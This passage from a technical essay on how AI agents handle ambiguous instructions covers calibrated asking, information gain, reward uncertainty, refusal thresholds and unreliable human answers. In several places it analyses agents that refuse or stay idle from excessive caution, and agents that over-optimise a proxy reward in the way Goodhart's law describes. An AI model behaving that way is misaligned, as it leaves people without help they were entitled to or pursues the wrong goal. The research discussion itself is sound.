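so a high score means that the model did badly. It sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st score. If the 341st score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

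This works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 400 old scores and one new one, the chance that the new one is among the lowest 341 is at least 341/401, or 85%, and in that case the right option is above the threshold. An unlucky calibration set could still give a threshold that is too strict, so Ren and colleagues keep slightly more options than this calculation requires, which makes the 85% guarantee hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

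The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Inaccurate confidence lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still chose the right action as often as they had specified, but it asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

It also depends on several other assumptions: new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the person must answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe everything relevant in the scene, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. Tests on real robots show how much the last assumption matters.

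| Test | Target | Chose the right action | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The robot's choices met the target, but in the kitchen it often failed to carry them out. It also needed a lot of help. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and in the sorting test the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method without calibration needed even more help to choose equally well.

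KnowNo controls the robot's average failure rate rather than weighing each decision. A 15% failure rate may be fine for misplaced fruit and unacceptable for metal bowls in microwaves, but ε is the same for both. The two approaches can also lead to different decisions in a single case. With a threshold of 0.3, KnowNo asks if the best two options have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. It acts if the best option has 0.65 and the other four share the rest, although the chance of a mistake is the same according to the model's probabilities.

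For a household, the calibration set may be the main obstacle. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took the researchers about an hour and a half, and they suggest that a robot could collect its own calibration data from the people in its home. But the guarantee would no longer hold if the household started making different kinds of requests.

A later test by another group was less favourable. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) compared KnowNo with the group's own system, AmbResVLM, on a set of instructions, half of which were ambiguous. In simulated scenes, KnowNo flagged 96% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 49% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. A robot that asked about everything would score 100% and 50%. AmbResVLM did hardly any better, with 97% and 52%. Even so, adding AmbResVLM to real robots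 raised their success rate from 69.6% to 97.1%. Asking unnecessary questions can be a good policy if they take little time to answer, but the success rate doesn't include that time.

### Information gain

Once the agent has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. The usual measure is information gain, which the agent can calculate from its posterior. For candidates with probabilities pᵢ, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

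H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The expected information gain of a question is then

EIG = H(now) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer).

If each candidate leads to exactly one answer, this equals the entropy of the answer. The best yes-or-no question is then the one where the agent is least sure how the principal will answer.

Suppose the principal wants one of eight mugs, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Four are blue, two are red and two are white. Four of the eight are on the top shelf, and one has a chip.

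| Question | How the answers divide the mugs | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the chipped one? | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |
| Is it red? | 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Is it on the top shelf? | 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| What colour is it? | 4, 2 and 2 | 1.5 bits |
| Which of these eight is it? | One each | 3 bits |

A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, so finding one mug among eight takes at least three such questions on average. The last question can find it in a single step, but the principal has to look at all eight mugs. That may be easy if they are lined up on a screen, but listening to a robot describe them would be tedious.

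Information gain also doesn't measure whether the answer matters. After one photograph of a blue mug, the calculation two sections ago gave "that very mug" a probability of 75%, so asking "Does it have to be this one?" gains 0.81 bits. If the photographed mug is on the shelf, the question is worthless, because bringing that mug is right under every candidate. If that mug has broken and there is another blue one, the answer determines whether the robot should bring the other mug or nothing. With L = 1, the question is then worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. An agent should first check that a difference matters, then use information gain to choose between questions about it.

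### Inputs that separate programs

Researchers on programming by example have worked on the same problem with goals that people actually give by example. A user shows a few inputs with the outputs they want, and the computer writes a program that fits. Excel's FlashFill feature does this for spreadsheet columns. Suppose a user turns "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace". The program could join the first initial to the last word or to the second word. Both rules give the same result for every two-word name, but the first rule turns "Mary Ann Evans" into "M. Evans" and the second turns it into "M. Ann".

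The usual way of dealing with this, described in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), is for the user to check the results and add another example if something is wrong. That works for a short column, but in a long one the user may never reach the row where the program fails. Showing users the program doesn't solve the problem either, because even those who could program did not gain enough confidence from reading it.

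Alternatively, the computer can find an input on which its candidate programs differ and ask the user what the output should be. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes several systems that do this, including FlashProg, and continue until the remaining programs agree on every input the system could ask about. One of them looks for the input that separates the most pairs of programs. With eight programs and two possible outputs, an even split separates 4 × 4 = 16 pairs and a split of one against seven separates only 7, so this measure also favours even splits. *Choose, Don't Label* itself proposes offering the user a choice of answers instead of a blank to fill in.

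A computer can quickly run a thousand programs on an invented name, and the user only has to type the correct result. Similarly, a household robot can show the principal a picture of a blue bowl and ask whether that bowl would be acceptable.

### Choosing questions for a language model

Because a language model has no ready-made list of candidate solutions, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has the model write 20, along with five possible questions. The model then works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one. The system asks the question whose answers divide the 20 solutions most evenly. This method assumes that all 20 are equally likely and that the user answers truthfully.

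They first tested it on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions. One model had to guess which of 15 animals was the answer, and another model answered its questions. After each question, the guesser listed ten animals in order of likelihood. Scores ranged from 10, if the right animal was first, to 0, if it wasn't on the list. These are the average scores after the tenth question.

| How the system chose each question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
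|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| The model picked the best of five | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain, solutions equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Information gain, using the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Information gain helped all three models, though GPT-4o mini did almost as well by picking from its own five questions. Surprisingly, the questions got worse when the system weighted the solutions by how likely the model thought they were (last row). Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the models were biased towards certain answers. The choice of animals, which included a pangolin, an emperor scorpion and a manta ray, may have contributed. A model that expects people to think of a dog or a cat would have done badly here but might do well with real players. Similarly, an agent fetching mugs usually benefits from knowing what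 most people want.

The second test used programming problems, and the questions were test cases. One benchmark problem says to "remove all elements that occur more than once" from a list. The list [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] is a good question because the program could return either [4, 3, 5] or [3]. In the closed version, the model proposed an input and an output, and the user accepted or rejected the pair. In the open version, the model proposed only the input, and the user supplied the output. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

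| Benchmark and model | No questions | Closed | Closed, chosen by information gain | Open | Open, chosen by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 46% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | About 71% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 32% | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o mini | About 36% | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

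Choosing questions by information gain always helped, though by very little for GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, the easier benchmark. On APPS, GPT-4o mini gained more from the method than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which doesn't fit Kobalczyk and colleagues' claim that it matters less for more capable models. Both models are old now, and newer ones may write better questions without the method.

Not all of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity. The system discarded programs that failed the tests collected so far, and the extra examples may also have helped with problems that were clear but difficult. The correct program stood in for the user, and it never makes a mistake or gets tired. The method also doesn't determine whether a task is ambiguous or when to stop asking, since the researchers treated every question as equally burdensome and fixed the number of questions in advance. The ask-or-act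 rule could decide both if the agent had usable probabilities.

### Learning to ask in a simulated house

An agent in a house also has to find the candidates. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ask-to-Act task, in which a simulated robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The house contains several cups and only one is right, so the robot has to find them and ask yes-or-no questions about colour, type, location or size.

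A small vision-language model was trained on this task with reinforcement learning. Training rewarded it for finishing the job, for completing steps along the way and for each useful question, and penalized it for taking extra time and asking more questions than necessary. To determine which questions were useful, another language model received a full description of the house and the right cup and generated the best sequences of questions.

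| Agent | Success in new houses | Success with harder ambiguities | Questions asked, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with all the rewards | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 and 2.5 times |
| Trained without a reward for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 and 2.9 times |
| Trained on success alone | 0% | 0% | None |
| Trained to imitate examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 and 0.8 times |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 and 1.1 times |

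The agent rewarded only for success never asked anything. Asking would have been worth it, but an untrained agent is very unlikely to search a house, ask the right questions and deliver the right cup by chance, so it probably never received the reward it needed to learn from. An agent may therefore need a separate reward for good questions, even if the only reason to ask is to do the job properly.

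The best agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed to. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions that could ask up to four extra questions without a penalty. As the allowance grew, the agents succeeded more often but asked more, so the designer or the user has to choose between more success and fewer questions. Some of the difficulty came from having to explore. GPT-4o succeeded 96.2% of the time in new houses when it was given a complete text description of the house and some worked examples, but 61.8% of the time when it had to build up the description by exploring.

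The Ask-to-Act robot chose from ready-made skills such as picking up a named object. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot that could respond to "Give me the mug" with a question and then control its own arm. They first taught a vision-language model to ask such questions and use the answers. When they then trained it on arm movements, it completely lost the ability to ask, even if they adjusted only part of the model. They solved this by freezing the part that asks and training only the parts that move the arm. BACE also freezes the model that writes its questions, so further training cannot damage either system's ability to ask.

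### Questions about what a demonstrator neglected

Information gain depends on the agent's current beliefs, so an agent that is confidently wrong expects to learn little from asking. Demonstrations can cause this problem when the person giving them neglects a feature, such as how close a cup of coffee gets to somebody else. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, described in the previous section, addresses this by asking for more demonstrations.

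Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot shows two routes, A and B, and the person says which is better. The robot assumes that they choose A with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R is the total reward of a route under the person's preferences. It picks the pair of routes whose comparison has the highest information gain.

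Before asking anything, the robot keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated carefully. It discards its conclusions about neglected features and treats every value as equally plausible, and it assumes irrelevant features have a value near zero. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so questions about them have the highest information gain. In the coffee example, the robot would show two routes that pass the other person at different distances.

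In simulations with a robot arm, this method learned the person's preferences faster than starting from the unedited beliefs. The advantage averaged 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and reached 30.8% after four in the best case. A version that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept the unedited beliefs learned more slowly. As in the Twenty Questions test, the agent asked better questions once it stopped relying on an unjustified belief.

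Editing can also do harm. When the robot wrongly decided that the person had neglected a feature, it discarded something it had already learned, and its routes were worse until the answers made up for the loss.

The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Merker and colleagues tested both ideas with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks in each condition. The edited beliefs and the explanations each led to significantly better results, and the combination did better still. People also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, but did not significantly prefer having one. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. This seemed to be a real problem in the simulations. When the person had neglected only one feature, questions with explanations helped at first, but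 the results later got worse because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the rest. In both this user study and their earlier one, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

The type of question affects how much effort it takes to answer, as well as how useful the answer is. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical effort of comparing routes at 3.8, while those who guided the arm by hand in the earlier study rated theirs at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, but not significantly, and the two groups were different people. Comparisons could still let someone answer who cannot easily move a robot arm.

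### Looking before asking

Liu and Yang built a robot that can find some missing information for itself. At each step, a vision-language model decides whether to move the robot's camera for another look, ask a question or select an object, based on the instruction, the pictures so far and anything the user has said.

One experiment compared a robot that could move its camera with three methods that could not. One picked an object immediately, one asked about its top candidate ("do you mean this one?"), and one described the visible scene and asked the user to choose. Each method had one attempt at each of nine scenes. The robot that could move its camera found the right object in all nine, each asking method found it in seven, and the method that picked immediately found it in two.

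Looking also improved the questions. In one scene, a user wanted one of three boxes of medicine. The robot with the fixed camera could only ask about a "white object on the left" or an "object on the right with a striped side". After moving closer, the other robot could read the packets and ask about the medicines by name. The user replied that they wanted something for their stomach, which would have been little help to a robot that had not read the labels.

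Looking also takes time and energy, so the ask-or-act rule applies to it in the same way, with c as that time and energy. In many homes, a few seconds of camera movement will be less trouble than an interruption, so the robot should look first if a look might resolve the ambiguity. Liu and Yang did not assign a value of c to either looking or asking, and in one scene asking may have been the better choice. To find the first volume among two books with the same title, their robot moved its camera 16 times, while both of the asking methods got the right book with one question.

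## When should the agent serve several candidates at once, or refuse?

An agent should serve several candidate goals at once when one plan can satisfy most of them with little effort, and refuse when everything it could do is worse, on average, than doing nothing. Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, illustrates the first case with an agent that has learned to reach a red door in a maze. The door was the only red thing in the maze, and each episode ended when the agent reached it. The agent then enters a new maze where the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window.

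### The blue door and the red window

At least six reward functions fit the training. The reward might have been for a red door, any door or any red object. Because every episode ended at the door, the agent also can't tell whether the reward was for reaching the object or for each turn spent next to it. Armstrong considers the per-turn rewards less likely.

| The reward is for | "Reach" version | "Stay" version |
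|---|---|---|
| A red door | Nothing to reach | Nowhere to stay |
| Any door | Go to the blue door | Stay by the blue door |
| Any red object | Go to the window | Stay by the window |

The red-door rewards don't affect the plan, because no plan earns anything under them. The other two "reach" rewards are compatible, since the agent can go to the door and then to the window. At first, then, it should visit both. The order depends on the layout and the probabilities. If the door and window are equally far away, the agent should first visit the one more likely to be the goal, in case the episode ends there.

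Once the agent has visited both the door and the window, each "reach" reward is either already earned or wrong, so only the "stay" rewards matter. The expected reward for a turn by the door is the probability that the intended reward is for staying by doors, and the same holds for the window. Since the agent can't stay by both, it should stay by whichever is more likely to be right. Armstrong says that if it could ask which reward was intended, it should be willing to give up some reward for the answer. In CoinRun, the cautious version of ACE similarly maximised the average of two reward functions.

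### When averaging is safe

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide to what people want once someone tries hard to maximise it. Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that an agent can largely avoid this problem by maximising the probability-weighted average of its candidate rewards instead of only the most likely one. The argument has three further conditions, and each can fail.

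The true reward has to be among the candidates, and its probability must not be unfairly low. If the designer wanted the agent to leave the maze, but the blue door opens onto a cupboard, none of the six rewards is right. Even when the true reward is among the candidates, a learning method that favours simple rules may give it too low a probability, because what people want is often complicated. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to ensure.

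The rewards also have to be on comparable scales. Suppose the agent has 100 turns, and the door and the window are each five steps from the start, in opposite directions. Leaving out the red-door rewards, it gives 45% to each "reach" reward, 6% to staying by the door and 4% to staying by the window. If it goes straight to the door and stays there for the other 95 turns, it can expect

0.45 + 0.06 × 95 = 6.15.

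Visiting the window first leaves 85 turns by the door, so the agent can expect

0.45 + 0.45 + 0.06 × 85 = 6.00.

The agent therefore never visits the window, although there is a 45% chance that one visit was all the designer wanted. The unlikely "stay" reward outweighs the others only because the agent receives it every turn. If the agent first rescales each reward to a maximum of 1, going straight to the door is worth 0.51 and visiting both is worth 0.95. Armstrong notes that every standard way of rescaling introduces its own small distortions.

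Finally, the rewards must include any diminishing returns. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot assigns a 50.1% probability to being rewarded for each turn it spends on a left-hand square, and 49.9% to getting the same reward for each turn on a right-hand square instead. It goes left and stays there forever. That is the best plan if the hundredth turn is worth as much as the first, but few human wants are like that. Suppose instead that after n turns on a square, the next is worth 1/(log n + 1). After 100 turns on the left, another is worth 0.18, while the first turn on the right is still worth 1. With these rewards, the robot keeps moving back and forth between the squares.

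Averaging can also lead the robot to a compromise. If a third square is worth 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second, its average is 0.60, so the robot stays there instead of on the left, which averages 0.501. But a square worth 1.5 under the first reward and −0.1 under the second averages 0.70, so the robot would go there even though this does harm if the second reward is the true one.

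### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this kind of uncertainty to reward functions written by a designer. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her test environment contains only grass, dirt and targets, so her reward function doesn't mention lava, which the robot later encounters.

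Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and assumes that she wrote one that works well in the environment she had in mind. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV).

V is the true reward the robot would expect to earn in the test environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the true reward. With no lava in the test environment, V is the same whether Alice hates lava or loves it, so her stated reward gives no evidence about lava, even if it assigns lava a value of zero.

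A photograph can be uninformative for the same reason. If all the mugs in the cupboard were blue when the principal took the picture, the principal had no reason to think about colour, so the picture is weak evidence about whether a white mug would do.

The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a route across one square of lava is four steps shorter than the way round, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Compared with going round, the shortcut is then worth −6, 4 or 14. The average is 4, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava, just as it would if lava were known to be harmless. The worst case is −6, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case among a sample of rewards from the posterior. *Risk-averse Batch Active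 Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

The tests used simulated maps and a simulated designer. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the cautious robot could recognise each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, unlike a robot that took the stated reward literally. In a second test, the cautious robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but one now read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

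Two harder tests described each square by 50 numbers instead of a terrain type. In the first, the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, and the robot avoided lava almost as well as before. In the second, the designer first used a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, and every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use a reward based on the 50 numbers to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

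Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If every candidate gives the robot's starting position a value of zero, the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly, which amounts to refusing. The researchers got better results by setting the zero at the average from training, so that the robot tried to behave as it would have in training. They think this worked because the test maps usually still had a route like the training ones.

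Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

### Three rules that disagree

Averaging, planning for the worst case and minimising regret can each lead to a different choice. Suppose a principal sends a shopping agent a photograph of a blue mug and writes "get me this". There is a 60% chance that any blue mug would do and a 40% chance that the principal wants the exact mug in the photograph, which they left at a friend's house. The agent has found a similar mug in a shop. It can buy it at a discount with no right of return, pay more for one it can return, or buy nothing.

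| Action | Any blue mug (60%) | That very mug (40%) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy without returns | 10 | −6 | **3.6** | −6 | 6 |
| Buy with returns | 5 | −2 | 2.2 | −2 | **5** |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 |

Regret is again the shortfall from the best option under the same candidate. If any blue mug would do, buying nothing has a regret of 10. If only that mug will do, buying the discounted mug, which can't be returned, is 6 worse than buying nothing. An agent that averages over the candidates buys the discounted mug, and one that plans for the worst case buys nothing. An agent that minimises its largest regret buys the returnable mug, as long as it can't choose at random.

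Only averaging uses the probabilities. An agent that averages would switch to the returnable mug if the chance that any blue mug would do fell below 4/9, and would buy nothing if it fell below 2/7. The other two rules give the same answers whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so somebody has to keep far-fetched candidates off the list.

The worst-case rule can also fail when the principal might want something the agent can't provide. Suppose every action scores −6 under that candidate. The worst case is then −6 for all three actions, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Minimising regret still works, because every action has zero regret under that candidate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar problem in training. An agent trained to do well in its worst level can still learn the wrong goal if some levels offer little reward whatever it does.

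The essay *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* argues that averaging over candidate goals gives an agent only a weak reason to hedge. Suppose the true goal has a probability of 40%, and an action is worth −1 under that goal and +1 under all the others. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the agent goes ahead. When every candidate scores an action +1 or −1, only a candidate with a probability above one half is sure to determine the sign of the average. In the comments, Armstrong replies that this argument assumes roughly linear rewards. If losing something important is worth −10 instead of −1, the average becomes 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, and the agent holds back.

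*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes the opposite criticism, that worst-case planning ignores trade-offs. If things are already going badly under one candidate, a worst-case planner would give up almost any amount under the others for a tiny chance of improving that one. The essay argues that any good reason for caution can be included in the average as a penalty. A commenter gives the counterexample of an enemy who has laid landmines where a driver is most likely to go. The driver has no reliable probabilities to average with, so it makes sense to plan for the worst. A principal who shows an agent a photograph is not trying to trick it, so averaging is usually a better starting point for an errand, provided the agent has a realistic idea of how bad each mistake would be.

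Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two rules by maximising

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst cases).

The worst cases might be the worst 5% of the posterior, and λ runs from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (plain averaging). In the mug example, the agent buys nothing if λ is below 0.48, the returnable mug if λ is between 0.48 and 0.74, and the discounted mug if λ is above 0.74. Brown and colleagues suggest more caution for a car that encounters a strange object on the road than for a vacuuming robot that encounters a strange pattern on the floor.

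One test of the method used a small grid with red and white squares. The agent saw one demonstration that kept to white squares, which left open how bad the red ones were. With plain averaging, the agent took a short cut across the red squares. At the most cautious setting, it avoided red altogether when it measured its reward against the demonstrator's. When it measured total reward, it still crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and avoiding red entirely meant crossing more of them. A cautious agent therefore doesn't always copy the demonstrator, and the result again depends on the reference point.

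### The refusal threshold

Suppose, as in the previous section, that the right choice earns 1 and a wrong one costs L, and let refusing be worth 0. An agent whose best candidate has probability p should refuse when

p − (1 − p)L < 0, which means p < L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.9 for L = 9 and 0.99 for L = 99. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the same rule in tests of language models. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, since a mistake loses 9 points and "I don't know" scores 0.

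He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow such instructions. They traced the failure of an earlier attempt largely to the training method, which scores a group of answers to the same question and divides the scores by their spread. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, a penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Without the division, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to adjust to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's refusal rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. These were questions of mathematics, science and fact, so the model may be better or worse at judging what a principal meant.

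Refusing is often not the only alternative to guessing. If another option is worth v whichever candidate is right, the agent should act on its best guess only when

p > (v + L)/(1 + L).

Suppose the principal wants one of two mugs, and bringing only that mug is worth 1. Bringing both might be worth 0.8, because the principal has to send one back. Asking first is worth 0.9 if the question lowers the value by 0.1 and the answer is reliable.

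| Alternative to guessing | Value | Confidence needed to guess, L = 1 | Confidence needed to guess, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bring both mugs | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With these values, an agent that can ask or bring both mugs should never refuse outright. Refusing can also be worth less than 0, since the principal may be left without a drink. If refusing is worth −1 and L is 9, the threshold for refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.8. In Armstrong's maze, visiting the wrong object wastes only time, so L is close to zero and the agent has almost no reason to refuse.

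### Grounds for refusing

One reason to refuse is that no candidate is present. If the principal wants the photographed mug and it isn't in the house, every mug the robot could bring has zero probability of being the right one, which is below the threshold for any positive L. Asking which mug they meant won't produce it, but reporting that it is missing lets the principal choose a substitute. In the RoboAbstention tests, models abstained far more often when the referent was missing than when it was ambiguous.

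The agent may also be unable to reach the principal. It then can't ask, which changes what it should do at some levels of confidence. Suppose L = 9 and a robot can't bring both mugs. At a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.8, it should ask if it can. If it can't ask, it should go ahead at 0.95 and refuse at 0.8. If the principal is only asleep, the robot can wait until morning to ask, but the delay also counts against asking.

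The most serious reason to refuse is that a mistake could not be undone. When the agent can fix a mistake, L is only the effort of fixing it, such as another trip to the kitchen. If the principal showed the photograph to say which mug to throw away, a mistake might destroy something irreplaceable, and the threshold could be 0.99 or higher. An agent can use such a threshold only if its confidence is very accurate. The model trained by He and colleagues was right 81% of the time when its target was 90%, so such a model should not rely on its own confidence for an irreversible action.

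### Does caution lead to paralysis?

A cautious agent may do nothing useful. Brown and colleagues mention a car that never merges onto a busy motorway and a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. The problem gets worse as the agent considers more candidates, because almost any action is bad under at least one of them. Worst-case planning is especially prone to this, but an agent that uses the refusal threshold will also refuse most requests if it treats every mistake as a catastrophe.

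The agent can avoid much of the paralysis by applying the strict threshold only to the step that it can't undo. Before that, a robot can go to the kitchen and look at the mugs, and a shopping agent can put one in the basket without paying. These steps have a small L, and they may reveal what the principal wants. Armstrong's 2019 essay assumes that the agent can learn nothing more about the true reward. Rohin Shah comments that if it can learn more, doing so is almost always better than settling on the average or the likeliest reward.

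*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested such first steps with joystick-controlled robot arms. The system estimates the probability of each goal from the person's movements, then chooses the motion that most reduces the expected remaining effort across the goals. The paper compares it with a system that waits until it is confident of one goal before helping.

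In one study, 23 people used a robot arm to pick up one of three bites of food with a fork. The system that waited took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31% of the time. The averaging system turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all three bites from the start. People finished faster with the averaging system, used the joystick less and preferred it.

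The results were more mixed in a simpler task, where ten people picked up objects from a table. They were again faster with the averaging system, but felt less in control and, if anything, preferred the other system. One participant complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own". An arm also has to choose before it gets too far. Moving forward helps with two objects while both are ahead of the hand, but once the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both.

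Combining caution with requests for help has theoretical support. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they couldn't recover from, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help if they entered one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that an agent can learn to act well even where some mistakes are permanent, if it can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps it takes. If the questions grew with the square root of the steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in its first million. This answers the objection that caution leads to paralysis, but only for an agent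 that can reach a mentor.

An agent can also offer several results and let the principal pick. SAM 3 already produces three outlines for each object it tracks, although it keeps only the most confident one. Suppose the right result is worth 1, and each option the principal has to look at subtracts 0.05. The agent should then include every candidate with a probability above 0.05. With probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, it should offer the first three, which is worth 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82. Guessing the most likely candidate would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if a wrong guess subtracts 1 (L = 1). Offering several results works only if the principal can reject an option without harm, so an agent can show three drafts of an email but can't send all three and let the principal pick afterwards.

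## What if the principal answers wrongly, or never had one candidate in mind?

A clarification question is useful only if the principal has an answer to give. The ask-or-act rule allowed for mistakes by giving each answer a probability r of being right, but it still assumes that the principal had an intended referent. Someone who photographs the mug they drink from every morning probably knows whether another one would do, but they may never have thought about it if they photograph a mug in a shop window.

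### Options the principal cannot tell apart

A principal who knows what they want can still answer wrongly if they don't see how the options differ. In the essay *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures barely show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. The person ranks a world lower only when the pictures include mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, so the system may wrongly conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news.

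A household robot could make a smaller mistake of the same kind by showing the principal photographs of two blue mugs, one with a crack on the far side. If the principal says either will do, the robot has learned nothing about cracks. It ought to mention the crack, but it will only do so if it already suspects that cracks matter. Describing its plans instead of showing pictures would not solve the problem. Wentworth points out that the principal would then have to predict the consequences of each action, and a principal who agrees to the dishwasher may not know that it will strip the gilding off the rim.

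### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also understand the options and still give answers that depend on how the question is asked. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence. In one study, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

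The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make this effect disappear with an experiment designed to address 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly in front of psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when a principal answers one question about a mug.

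Part of the explanation seems to be that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they are asked for. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one give more weight to the amount they could win. When the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of cash, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also occurs without gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one with a lower cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

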